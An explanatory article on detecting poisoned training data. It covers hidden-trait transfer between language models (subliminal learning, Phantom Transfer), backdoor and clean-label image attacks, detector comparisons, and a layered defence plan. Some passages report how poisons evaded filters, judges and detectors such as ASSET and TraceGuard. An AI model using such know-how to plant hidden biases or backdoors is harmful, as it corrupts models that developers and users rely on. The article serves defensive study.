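Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to be closely related. It largely fails between model families, according to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), which also cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers can weaken it. The effects of the preference-data method, however, carry over to different student models.

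The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, was weak or absent at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They couldn't check this for the OpenAI models in the original study because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning procedure.

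Even a change of context can weaken the trait. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as in training, but in 13% when it had no system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

Results also vary between models and traits. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports one in a Llama model. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made that effect 1.3 times as strong. The dolphin trait gave the strongest result in the paraphrasing study but showed no effect in Nief and colleagues' main tests.

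### Filters tested against hidden traits

Since reading the text doesn't help, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to measure each example's effect on training. Their best method approximates the score

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(q),

where z is a training example, q is a question answered with the trait (such as "dog" for favourite animal), ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A high score means that training on z makes the answer in q more likely. The defender can then remove the highest-scoring examples, or keep them but stop the model from learning from their highest-scoring tokens.

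In one model, the top-ranked 10% of tokens were enough to produce the whole effect for dogs, but the ranking was much less reliable for elephants. Removing whole examples worked less well than removing tokens, and in one of the three models it had almost no effect except for dogs. One likely reason is that the signal is in a few tokens spread over many examples. The best token filter overall selected places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers, but a defender rarely has those other teachers. Both approaches also require the defender to know which trait to look for.

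Egan and colleagues removed that requirement. Their method needs several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. The defender trains a copy of the same model on each dataset and records how its parameters change. A hidden trait should change the parameters by a similar amount every time, while the skills needed for the tasks vary.

Suppose training on each of four datasets changes a model's parameters by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a "trait" direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a "skill" direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait. The defender can exaggerate this change in the model to see what the trait is, then remove it.

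Egan and colleagues report that this recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. But the method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, and it doesn't identify which examples carried the trait. It would also miss a trait that some datasets transmit much more strongly than others.

A related attack works across model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) trained models on short, ordinary-looking answers written by a model with a hidden bias toward a subject such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They tested a word-frequency filter and a model judge on this data and on some older kinds of poison. They gave the judge an exact description of every attack except the inserted-trigger one. The table gives the recall of both detectors.

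| Poisoned data | Word-frequency filter | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes that plant a hidden behaviour | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects | 4–5% | 1–6% |

The filters flagged clean data about as often as they flagged the Phantom Transfer data, so they performed close to chance. When Draganov and colleagues deleted 10% of the data at random, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Using the judge to choose what to delete lowered this to 64%, and having another model paraphrase every answer in the data lowered it to 60%.

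Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE didn't stop the attack either, but they had little chance of working in this test. Draganov and colleagues ran them on features from a separate text model, although these detectors normally use the poisoned model's own features. The main datasets also contained only poisoned examples, so there was no clean majority to compare them with.

Phantom Transfer is a threat mainly to companies that get much of their fine-tuning data from one source. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so the 250-document result doesn't apply to it. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test human reviewers, who might notice patterns that the judge missed.

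Questioning the finished model worked better than filtering its training data. Draganov and colleagues asked models questions such as what their favourite thing was. A judge found something odd in every test of the standard attack and in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the model showed the preference the attack had instilled only after a trigger.

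## Detection rates compared across the categories

In the common ranking, label poisoning is easiest to detect, backdoors are harder and clean-label attacks are hardest. Testing this order requires having the same inspector or detector check several kinds of poison under similar conditions, which few studies have done.

### What people notice

Zeng and colleagues made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned a different three to each dataset. The annotators looked at each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

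| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% |
| Label and image | 10 | 11% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% |

The professional annotators also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. Flagging 10% of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisons, so the annotators did little better than guessing on the image-only attacks.

If reviewers with the same error rates checked all 50,000 photographs in the running case, they would wrongly flag about 4,500 clean ones. If the 500 poisons had false labels, the reviewers would also flag about 458 of them, and 9% of their flags would be correct. If the poisons were clean-label, the reviewers would flag at most 70 of them, and at most about 1.5% of their flags would be correct, compared with 1% if they flagged photographs at random.

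People find label poisoning and ordinary backdoors about equally hard to detect, but attacks with correct labels are much harder. The gap between the 8% and 11% miss rates means little, because the 8% represents about 25 misses in 300 judgements. The ten attacks that changed both label and image used triggers ranging from visible patches to slight warping. People caught these poisons about as often as plain label flips, so they were probably noticing the false labels rather than the triggers.

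The study used a single dataset of tiny images, and people might do better or worse with larger images. Its one label-only attack gave each poisoned image a random wrong label. Zeng and colleagues argue that targeted flips would be equally hard for people to detect because people judge each image separately. That seems doubtful, since a cat labelled "dog" is easier to miss at this size than a cat labelled "truck". All five image-only attacks were clean-label backdoors, three of them versions of Narcissus, so the 86% figure doesn't cover triggerless attacks. The study also had no separate category for injected records.

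### Five programs and four attacks

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated methods on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Each method scores images for suspiciousness:

- **Pixel distance** measures how far an image is from the average image of its class.
- **Reconstructed centre** does the same, but replaces the average with a typical image of the class, reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data.
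- **Spectral filtering** uses the score from spectral signatures.
- **Loss scanning** treats a low loss in the first five passes through the data as suspicious, because networks tend to learn backdoors quickly.
- **Self-influence** estimates how much each image influences the training loss and treats a small influence as suspicious.

To find clean images, Zeng and colleagues took the 100 least suspicious images in each class. They measured the method's precision as the share of those 100 in the attacked class, "dog", that were clean.

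Precision is misleading unless we know what random selection would achieve. Loss scanning had similar precision on targeted label flips (69%) and BadNets (67%), but it did much worse than chance on the flips and about as well as chance on BadNets. Poisons made up a sixth of the images labelled "dog" in the first test and a third in the second, so random selection would have had a precision of 83% and 67%, matching the shares of clean images.

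To allow for this, Zeng and colleagues divide the share of poisons in the selection by the share expected from random selection. For loss scanning on label flips, that is 31% divided by 16.7%, or about 1.9. A perfect selection scores 0, and anything above 1 is worse than chance. Here are the ratios for all four attacks, including Poison Frogs, the feature-collision attack:

| Method | Targeted label flips | BadNets | Poison Frogs | Narcissus |
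|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reconstructed centre | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| Spectral filtering | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Loss scanning | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Self-influence | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Even these ratios aren't perfectly comparable, because the worst possible score depends on the poison rate. It is 3 for BadNets, 6 for the label flips and 10 for the other two attacks.

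Only the reconstructed centre follows the common ranking, in which label flips are easiest to detect, BadNets next and the two clean-label attacks hardest. Loss scanning and self-influence did worst on label flips and best on Poison Frogs, but their advantage there is slight. Loss scanning picked about eight Poison Frogs poisons, where random selection would pick ten, give or take three.

A result far worse than chance can still show that the poisons left a trace. In the Narcissus test, all 100 dog images selected as clean using the reconstructed centre were poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was. The method separated the poisoned images from ordinary dogs extremely well, but ranked them as the most typical dogs. The model had presumably learned the Narcissus pattern as the best sign of a dog, so the reconstructed dog contained that pattern.

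Loss scanning has a similar problem with flipped labels. It picked the images with the highest early loss as clean, but a network usually learns flipped labels slowly, so a loss-based label audit would flag those same images. When an attacker flipped 20% of all labels at random, about 90% of the images that loss scanning selected as clean had false labels. A defender could get good results by reversing the score, but only if they knew the attack was label poisoning.

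Results also vary greatly within a category. In further tests, spectral filtering had a ratio of 0.2 on random label flips and 1.0 on targeted ones. Self-influence picked no poisons from a label-consistent backdoor but did only slightly worse than chance on Narcissus, another clean-label backdoor.

### Backdoors with false and correct labels

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors on 12 backdoor attacks, eight dirty-label and four clean-label. They measured recall, the share of poisoned samples each detector caught. The table gives average recall for each kind of attack on CIFAR-10 and the average false positive rate across all 12 attacks.

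| Detector | Dirty-label recall | Clean-label recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 97% | 28% | 20% |
| AGPD | 94% | 25% | 4% |
| SPECTRE | 87% | 84% | 3% |
| SCAn | 48% | 24% | 0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 80% | 90% | 5% |
| Beatrix | 74% | 96% | 4% |
| Confusion training | 72% | 98% | 3% |
| FLARE | 37% | 49% | 10% |
| SCR | 99.6% | 100% | 2% |

SCR, the researchers' own method, detected almost all the poisons. Four of the other eight detectors did better when the labels were false, and the rest did better when they were correct. PSBD, which measures how predictions shift when parts of the network are randomly switched off, missed most of the clean-label poisons. Beatrix, which compares complex patterns in an example's features with those in clean examples, missed few of them.

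SPECTRE's group depends on one attack, COMBAT, a clean-label backdoor that poisoned half of its target class. SPECTRE found only 38% of COMBAT's poisoned samples. Among attacks with a 1% poison rate, it found 94% of the dirty-label poisoned samples and 99% of the clean-label ones. SPECTRE also had an advantage in these tests because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples.

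The common ranking of attacks by difficulty does not hold in general for detection programs. Whether a backdoor's labels are correct is a poor guide to how easily a program will detect it, unless we also know which program is used.

SCR succeeds on both kinds because it detects an effect they share. It approximates each photograph's features as closely as it can with a weighted average of the features of 30 verified clean photographs with the same label, then examines the remainder. A single odd remainder may just come from an unusual photograph, but a trigger tends to shift many remainders in the same direction. This approach suits backdoors with one target class. The study didn't include any label-only or triggerless attacks, and Yang and colleagues focused on backdoors that worked more than 80% of the time, so the results don't show how well the detectors find weaker attacks.

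Smutny's programs for handwritten digits are another exception to the ranking. They caught every heavily altered digit, but the one trained on 4s gave many 1s and 9s higher scores than real 4s, so it would have missed those 1s and 9s if an attacker had labelled them "4".

### Why results from different papers don't combine

Recall figures depend heavily on how each test was set up, so comparing them across papers is not a reliable way to rank the categories.

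*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that they often choose poison rates arbitrarily and that many don't report how well an attack works without a defence. The poison rate can determine whether a detection method beats chance. When Zeng and colleagues raised the share of poisons in the target class from 10% to 40%, loss scanning on Poison Frogs went from slightly better than chance to worse than chance, with a ratio of 1.3.

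The dataset matters just as much. Zeng and colleagues ran the pixel-distance method against targeted label flips in three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The ratios were 0.8, 0.05 (nearly perfect) and 1.5 (worse than chance). In Yang and colleagues' tests of the clean-label backdoor attack BAAT, confusion training found all the poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 98% in CIFAR-100 and none in Tiny ImageNet. However, the poison rate also differed between those tests.

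Deleting more data also raises recall. Dey and Islam report that their neighbour test caught 68% of dog-to-cat flips when it flagged 2,728 photographs. With a lower threshold, it flagged 5,917 and caught 96%. Attack success rates don't show how much data a defence deleted. In the *SAGE* tests, two defences did equally well against gradient matching, but one deleted about 900 photographs and the other about 20,000.

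Papers also report different quantities, such as recall, AUROC or the precision of a clean selection, and these figures aren't directly comparable.

### The four categories against the five checks

The table below compares the four categories on the five routine checks. "Measured" means researchers ran the check, or a close equivalent, on that kind of attack. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the attack works.

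Only the human-review row compares several categories under the same conditions. In the label-audit row, the label-poisoning figures come from Dey and Islam, and the injection entry from Koh and colleagues' tests on linear classifiers. The backdoor entry is based on Zeng and colleagues' loss scores. For clean-label attacks, the low figure comes from *SAGE* and the high one from Peri and colleagues.

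The effect of poisoning on held-out accuracy varies more than the usual account suggests. Poisoning 5% of the training set with BadNets lowered the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 95.3% to 84.0%, a much larger drop than 1,000 targeted label flips caused. On traffic signs, BadNets lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Injection can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with mislabelled, adversarially altered malware still did well on clean data.

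| Check | Label poisoning | Injection | Backdoor | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Inferred: passes | Inferred: passes | Inferred: passes | Inferred: passes |
| Summary statistics | Inferred: visible if class counts change and the correct counts are known | Inferred: visible if the records are extreme or numerous | Inferred: visible if the target class grows and its correct size is known | Inferred: passes if existing images are altered slightly |
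| Label audit | Measured: finds 68% to 91% of FLIP's label flips at a fixed cut-off | Measured: grouped records can pass a loss filter | Measured: early loss does no better than chance on BadNets | Measured: finds between 4% and nearly all triggerless poisons |
| Human review | Measured: finds 92% | Inferred: finds many false labels but few subtle changes | Measured: finds 89% | Measured: finds under 14% of clean-label backdoor poisons |
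| Held-out accuracy | Measured: falls from 95% to 72% with 20% random flips, and to 92% with 1,000 targeted flips | Measured: ranges from little change to a large drop | Measured: ranges from no visible change to an 11-point drop | Measured: falls by 0.2 to 4 points |

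## Choosing detection methods when the attack is unknown

Most of the tests described so far gave the detector information that a company wouldn't have. For example, Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisons, and *SAGE* started with two poisons from the attack it was looking for. The company in the running case has only 50,000 photographs from the web. It doesn't know whether any of them are poisoned, how many are, or what kind of attack was used.

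Running every detector and deleting whatever any of them flags would remove many clean photographs. If ten detectors each flag 3% of the clean photographs independently, together they flag about 26%, or 13,000. Deleting only the photographs that all ten flag would remove almost no poison, because each kind of poison is visible to only some detectors. The company therefore has to choose methods that cover different kinds of attack, and it needs to know what each method requires.

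| Method | Suits | What it reads | What it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and hash checks | Injection | Where each file came from and whether it has changed | Source records, original hashes | Data that was malicious from the start |
| Outlier and duplicate filters | Injection of extreme or copied records | Distance from the class or from neighbours | Features, usually labels | Groups of poisons inside the normal range |
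| Label audit on outside features | Label poisoning and other false labels | Fit between label and input | Labels, an outside network | Correct labels, and classes that look alike |
| Spectral methods and clustering | Dirty-label backdoors | The poisoned model's features | Labels, a model trained on the suspect data | Poisons that blend in with clean data |
| Confusion training | Backdoors | Labels the model still predicts after disruptive training | A base set, a model trained on the suspect data | Triggers that resemble the class's own features |
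| Trigger reconstruction | Backdoors with a small, fixed trigger | The finished model | Clean inputs, full access to the model | Large or varying triggers |
| Deep k-NN | Feature collision and similar triggerless attacks | Labels of neighbours in feature space | Labels, features like those the attacker targeted | Gradient matching |
| SAGE | Clean-label attacks | Similarity to confirmed examples | A few known poisons and clean examples | Probably poisons unlike the known ones |
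| Induced separation | Backdoors with false or correct labels | Loss after training that pushes poisons and clean data apart | A base set, a model trained on the suspect data | Attackers who know the defender's networks |
| Agreement among corpus features | Poisoned image-text pairs | Relations between images and captions | Captions, public encoders | Low poison rates |
| Tracing | Any attack that someone notices | Influence of training data on a known bad output | The bad output, the model, the training data | Attacks that nobody notices |

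### When the base set is contaminated

Several of these methods need a base set, and most studies assume that the defender has a clean one. Zeng and colleagues tested defences with a few poisons in the base set, including a frequency detector, which looks for unusual fine-grained patterns that triggers leave in an image. The detector found 99.95% of BadNets poisons when its base set was 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was a poison.

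Four other defences also did worse:

| Defence | Purpose | Poisons in the base set | Clean base set | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Decide whether a model has a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | 13% attack success | 82% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | 19% attack success | 63% attack success |
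| MW-Net | Train well despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91% accuracy | 82% accuracy |

The 3.11% figure may be an unusually bad case. In a later test, Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 reference images at random from a dataset with a 5% poison rate, so about five were probably poisoned. The frequency detector still found 45% of the BadNets poisons. Across five attacks, its recall ranged from 0.2% to 53%, down from 89% to 100% with clean reference images. Contamination therefore lowers recall severely, but by an amount that is hard to predict.

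If the company picked 100 photographs at random from data with a 1% poison rate, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them were clean. If a reviewer replaced any that looked suspicious, that chance would rise, at the human error rates given earlier, to about 89% for a dirty-label backdoor but to no more than 39% for a clean-label one.

### Sifting out clean photographs

Zeng and colleagues' solution, Meta-Sift, looks for a small number of photographs that are almost certainly clean rather than trying to find all the poisoned ones, which is harder.

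One method splits the data in two, trains a model on one part and measures its loss on the other. Suppose ten photographs have the label "frog", but two of them show cats with an added patch. A model trained on only the eight real frogs has no examples of the patch to learn from, so its loss on both cats is high. If one cat is in the training part, the model starts to associate the patch with "frog", and its loss on the other cat falls. The split with the highest loss should therefore leave both cats out of training.

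In symbols, the program looks for the training part B that maximises

Σ ℓ(θ(B); z), summed over every example z outside B,

where θ(B) is the model that results from training on B. B must contain equally many examples from each class and, if the defender assumes that poisons are a minority, at least half of the data.

Nobody could try every split of 50,000 photographs, so Meta-Sift gives each photograph a weight between 0 (left out) and 1 (used for training). A small second network sets the weight from the photograph's loss. The procedure is as follows:

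1. Train the model on all the data once, with every weight at 1.
2. Take a batch of photographs and make a trial update to the model, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the second network so that photographs with low weights have a high loss under the trial model. To save time, the program uses only some of the model's layers for this calculation.
4. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.
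5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every photograph has had a turn.
6. Do all of this several times from different random starts.
7. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the photographs, calculate their weights with each trained pair of networks, and average the results. Keep the photographs with the highest averages in each class.

Zeng and colleagues report that Meta-Sift selected 1,000 poison-free CIFAR-10 images under each of the 12 attacks they tried, in about 500 seconds of computing. It did the same for nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. With these sets, the frequency detector and the other defences worked about as well as with a base set known to be clean. They suggest that Meta-Sift can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which would be 2,500 photographs in the running case.

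They also let an attacker who knew the method alter the poisons to get higher weights. The poisons' weights rose, but the 1,000 images with the highest weights were still all clean. They tried this with only three attacks and describe designing a stronger one as an open question.

Meta-Sift can fail if poisons outnumber genuine examples in a class. For example, 500 poisons would outnumber the genuine photographs in a rare class with only 400, but not in the frog class, which has 5,000. Meta-Sift also seems to favour consistent, easily classified images, so a detector that relies on them may wrongly flag unusual clean ones. Its ranking is much less useful for finding poisons than for finding clean images, as the *SAGE* tests showed.

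### Pushing poisons and clean data apart

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, train a network specifically to respond differently to poisons and clean data. Like confusion training, ASSET needs a base set, but it needs no labels. The network gives each photograph one score per class, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Take a batch from the base set and adjust the network to make the scores for all classes equal.
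2. Take a batch of suspect photographs and adjust the network to make their scores as unequal as possible.

Clean suspect photographs resemble the base set, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them. Nothing in the base set resembles the poisons, so only the second step affects them. The program measures inequality by the variance of the scores. With three classes, scores of (2, 2, 2) have a variance of 0 and scores of (0, 0, 6) have a variance of 8. After training, clean photographs should look like the first case and poisons like the second. (If the suspect data have labels, the second step instead makes the network's predictions disagree with them, which works faster.)

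This simple version works poorly when poisons are rare. At a poison rate of 1%, a batch of 100 contains about one, so the second step acts almost entirely on clean photographs. ASSET therefore filters each batch before the second step. A very small network takes the outputs of a model trained on the suspect data as input, and is trained to output 0 for photographs from the base set and 1 for suspect ones. It can't do this consistently for clean photographs, because they appear in both sets, so the photographs it scores closest to 1 tend to be poisons. The second step uses only those.

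To choose a threshold, the program sets aside the half of the photographs with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and flags every photograph whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate, as long as it is below half.

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 against four dirty-label and three clean-label backdoors. Every detector that could use a base set received the same 1,000 clean images. The table gives averages over the seven attacks and shows Narcissus separately.

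| Detector | Recall | Recall on Narcissus | False positive rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 49% | 0% | 32% | 67% |
| Spectral signatures | 52% | 0% | 4% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 68% | 0% | 3% | 51% |
| Beatrix | 70% | 12% | 2% | 39% |
| Confusion training | 84% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| ASSET | 96% | 92% | 1% | 3% |

Narcissus used 25 poisons in this test and worked 99.7% of the time without a defence. ASSET found 23 of them but also flagged about 170 clean images, so roughly one in eight flagged images was poisoned. Pan and colleagues attribute confusion training's failure to the Narcissus trigger, which is closely entangled with the target class's features. Confusion training missed only one of 25 BadNets poisons with the same base set, so the small number of poisons doesn't explain the failure. Several of the same researchers created Narcissus,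 Meta-Sift and ASSET, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Small differences in recall greatly changed how often the attack worked after retraining. SPECTRE detected 97% of 2,500 BadNets poisons, but the trigger still worked 35% of the time. ASSET detected 99.5%, and the trigger worked 3% of the time. Pan and colleagues treat a defence as having failed if more than 30 poisons remain, because that many could keep attack success above 30%.

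ASSET also had the highest average recall in tests where the company fine-tuned an existing model, at 97% compared with 70% for the next best method. The other detectors tend to do worse in this setting because the features of clean and poisoned images overlap more.

An attacker who knew the method, the data and the exact networks could partly evade ASSET. Recall fell to 61% for BadNets and 36% for Narcissus, and BadNets still worked 58% of the time after filtering. The changes that hid the poisons also weakened some attacks, and the modified Narcissus worked only 25% of the time even without any defence. When the attacker didn't know which network designs the defender used, recall stayed above 83% for every attack, although in one case ASSET also flagged 47% of the clean images. None of the tests included flipped labels without a trigger or triggerless attacks on a single photograph.

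### Agreement among several weak signs

ASSET needs a base set and a model trained on the suspect data, but TraceGuard (Li and colleagues, September 2026) needs neither. It checks collections of images paired with captions or other text before training, using public networks that convert images and text into vectors.

Suppose an attacker adds photographs of cats with captions that mention a "tree frog". Each photograph looks like other cats, but its caption is similar to captions of frogs. TraceGuard measures this kind of mismatch with six features:

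- **Neighbour support** (two features) measures how similar a caption is to the captions of similar images, and how similar an image is to the images with similar captions.
- **Neighbour disagreement** compares where the program ends up if it moves from an example to similar images and then to similar captions, or the other way round.
- **Support gap** measures how much less similar an example's neighbours are in text than in images, or the reverse.
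- **Phrase frequency** measures how often the most common phrase in the caption appears in the whole collection.
- **Erasure gain** measures how much better the caption fits similar images when the program removes one phrase, such as "tree frog".

Many innocent captions will be unusual on one of these measures. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It chooses one ranking as the main list and has to decide how much of it to delete. For each possible share p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count inside the top p minus the average count outside. It picks the p with the largest value of

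p(c − 2).

For instance, if c is 4.5 for the top 1%, 3.2 for the top 5% and 2.4 for the top 10%, the values are 0.025, 0.06 and 0.04, so the program starts with the top 5%. It then searches for phrases that are common in this group but rare elsewhere. This step can add poisons from lower down the list and remove unrelated examples from the group. If the program finds no such phrase, it searches for a sharp drop in the underlying feature values.

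Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 47% of the poisons and 23% of the clean data. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations, though one of these attacks barely worked even without filtering.

Detectors with high recall did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate test on this attack, removing only the detected poisons left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poison left 1.6%.

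Rewording the poisons could also defeat TraceGuard. When an attacker who knew the method used two alternative phrasings in one backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 13%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16%. For another attack, changing both images and text reduced recall to 1%, but the changes also weakened the attack itself, cutting its success with no defence in place from 87% to 8%.

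A low poison rate is a more basic problem. Li and colleagues varied the rate for one attack, BadCLIP++, and TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates they tested below 5%. It could also miss them for a company facing 500 poisons in 50,000 examples, or 1%. TraceGuard also can't be used to decide whether an attack has happened, because it removes data even when none is poisoned. It removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean collections with a single source and 20% from those with mixed sources.

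### Working back from a bad output

A company that misses poisoned examples before training gets another chance to find them if someone notices the model making a suspicious mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from such a mistake and looks for the training examples that caused it.

Suppose a customer reports that the classifier labels a photograph of a dog as a frog. The program groups the training photographs by their effect on the classifier's parameters, then approximately removes the influence of one group. If the classifier is still just as confident that the dog is a frog, that group probably didn't cause the error, and the program sets it aside. It divides the remaining photographs into new groups and repeats the process until only those likely to have caused the error are left.

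Shan and colleagues report a precision of over 98.4% and a recall of over 96.8% across the attacks they tested, and say that the method withstood four countermeasures. Most of the detectors described so far raise many more false alarms, but they have to search for an unknown effect, whereas tracing starts with a known one. Tracing can begin only after the attack has succeeded at least once. The company must also recognise the mistake as suspicious, which is more likely with a backdoor than with an attack on one photograph.

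Finding only some of the poisoned examples may not be enough to remove an attack. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which describes another method of tracing poisons from an affected input, cites an experiment in which researchers deleted a random half of the poisons and retrained the model. Even a simple BadNets backdoor survived, although deleting all the poisons removed it. *Potion* (2024) reports the same problem and proposes using the known poisons to change the trained model directly, instead of retraining it on data that still contains the others. This lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for an earlier method.

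In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, so nobody can inspect all the examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a way to trace a bad output to the participants responsible.

### A layered procedure for 50,000 photographs

Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining several layers of defence. In the running case, the company can start with the checks that need the least computation and train models only when a later check needs one. The numbers below are calculated for 500 poisons, using detection rates from the studies already described. They are a rough guide because those studies used different attacks and settings. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that poisons that pass one check are no harder for the next to find.

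Checking files, copies and sources takes minutes. It can expose a careless attacker who uploads 500 near-copies from one account, but it doesn't hinder a careful one. The company should keep the source records because it may need them later.

**The company can audit the labels with an outside network.** Dey and Islam's neighbour test flagged 68% of dog-to-cat flips and about 3.5% of correctly labelled photographs. At those rates, the company would delete 340 of the 500 mislabelled photographs and about 1,740 clean ones. Patched cats labelled "frog" should be at least as easy to find, since cats don't look much like frogs. The test misses clean-label poisons because their labels are correct.

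If the company plans to fine-tune a public network, it can run Deep k-NN on features computed from that network before fine-tuning. In one *SAGE* test of feature collision, Deep k-NN found 85 of 500 poisons and deleted about 190 clean photographs. It might find far more, as it did in Peri and colleagues' tests, or fewer if the attacker used gradient matching.

Meta-Sift takes a few minutes to choose a base set of 1,000 photographs, which a reviewer can check in about half an hour. The company then trains its first model on the remaining data, because it needs a model to run ASSET. Pan and colleagues' tests suggest that ASSET would miss about 3% of BadNets poisons and 8% of Narcissus poisons, and delete about 710 clean photographs.

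The table shows how many poisons remain after each step if the attacker used only one kind. Injection has no column because fabricated photographs can take any of these forms. If a step wasn't designed or tested for a kind of poison, that kind is counted as passing it.

| After this step | Clean photographs deleted so far | False labels, no trigger | Dirty-label backdoor | Clean-label backdoor | Triggerless clean-label attack |
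|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, copies and sources | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Label audit | 1,740 | 160 | 160 | 500 | 500 |
| Deep k-NN | 1,930 | 160 | 160 | 500 | 415 |
| ASSET | 2,640 | 160 | 5 | 40 | 415 |

The company now retrains on the remaining photographs, having lost about 5% of its clean ones. The 160 remaining false labels probably do little harm, because they make up only about 3% of the photographs labelled "dog". Five BadNets poisons are unlikely to create a backdoor, but 40 Narcissus poisons could, because 25 were enough in Pan and colleagues' tests. The company can use the retrained model to run ASSET again. If the remaining poisons are no harder to find than the first ones, about three will be left, and the company can retrain once more.

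Testing these models is difficult because the company can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger or the target. It can measure accuracy for each class and compare it with that of a model trained after deleting the same number of photographs at random. It can also use the base set to run ten searches for a small trigger, one per class. Finally, it can compare the first model's answers with the retrained model's on a large set of new photographs and examine the photographs whose answers changed.

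The triggerless attack is the biggest gap, since most of its poisons pass every step. Random crops and flips during training weaken some of these attacks, but the company may find the poisons only if someone reports the misread photograph. It should therefore keep the training data, including everything it deleted, along with each version of the model. If tracing then finds two or more poisons, the company can look for the rest with SAGE and check what else came from the same sources before it retrains again.

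The procedure would delete about the same number of clean photographs if nobody had attacked the company, so the deletions are not evidence of an attack. An attacker who knew every step could do better than the table suggests. The company can make that harder by keeping its choice of networks secret. In Pan and colleagues' tests, this secrecy preserved most of ASSET's recall.
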